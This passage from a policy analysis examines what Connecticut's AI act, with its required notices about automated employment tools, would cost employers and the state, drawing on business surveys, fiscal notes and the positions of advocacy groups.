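There appears to be no survey of whether Connecticut employers are ready for the act, how many use automated employment tools, or what they expect to spend. The available figures cover AI use in general and differ widely.

In CBIA's *2025 Survey of Connecticut Businesses* (2025), 36% of companies used AI in their operations, and 73% of the rest, or nearly half of all the companies, were unclear how to adopt it. In the same month, CBIA's *Connecticut Small Businesses Among Leading AI Adopters* (2025) reported a US Chamber of Commerce finding that 72% of the state's small businesses used AI. Nationally, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that only 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026.

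The surveys covered different businesses and probably used different definitions of "using AI". None of these figures is a good estimate of how many employers will have to give notices. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as an AI user but doesn't have to give notice of it. The surveys might also miss employers that use old ranking software and don't think of it as AI.

AI was employers' leading concern in the law firm Littler's 2026 national survey, and the share who named it had doubled in a year. The share who expected data privacy issues to affect their workplaces rose from 31% to 53%, according to CBIA's *Survey*. These concerns are poor evidence that employers are preparing, and the survey was not specific to Connecticut.

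### What the act costs

The state has estimated its own costs but not those of businesses. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) on the version that passed includes seven new employees for Tong's office: three lawyers, two technology analysts, a program manager and a paralegal. With benefits, they would cost about $887,000 in the year ending June 2028. A fiscal note does not provide funding, so the office may not have received money for all seven.

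Estimated costs for all agencies total $1.7 million to $2 million in the year to June 2027 and about $1.5 million the year after, excluding some items the analysts could not estimate. An earlier *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026), on the committee's version of the bill, listed more than $4.2 million for the first year. Nearly half of that was for the Office of Health Strategy, which has no cost in the later note.

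Much of the cost of a notice doesn't depend on how many people a business employs. Suppose the Hartford company pays a lawyer $2,000 to review its software and draft a notice, or about $67 per employee. A national insurer with 12,000 employees could pay ten times as much and still spend less than $2 per employee. These prices are invented, but the difference supports CBIA's complaint that the rules are harder on small and mid-sized employers without large human resources teams.

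In March, CBIA's *AI, Data Privacy Bills Advance Despite Growing Concerns* (2026) raised concerns about cost. CBIA opposed the employment sections because they could "unintentionally penalize employers for using common, lawful tools". That overstates the problem, since employers can keep using any lawful tool if they give the notice. CBIA also says it helped win narrower definitions, trade secret protections and enforcement by the Attorney General instead of private lawsuits, which all reduce the cost. It strongly supports the act's training programs.

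The technology trade group NetChoice preferred a federal framework, which would probably save the national insurer money. The Hartford company would save much less because it hires only in Connecticut.

The Connecticut AFL-CIO asked for impact assessments and human reviews, which would have cost employers far more than a notice. Connecticut labor groups appear not to have published a reply to CBIA's complaints about the final act. Giella reports that in California, the labor federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, welcomed that state's layoff law and three other bills as a way to "begin to put guardrails on AI at work".

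A small-employer exemption would have saved the Hartford company money, but its applicants might never have learned that software ranked them. Tong could reduce the cost and still keep applicants informed by publishing a model notice, though the act does not require him to. Small employers could then fill in the details from their vendors instead of each paying a lawyer to draft one from scratch.
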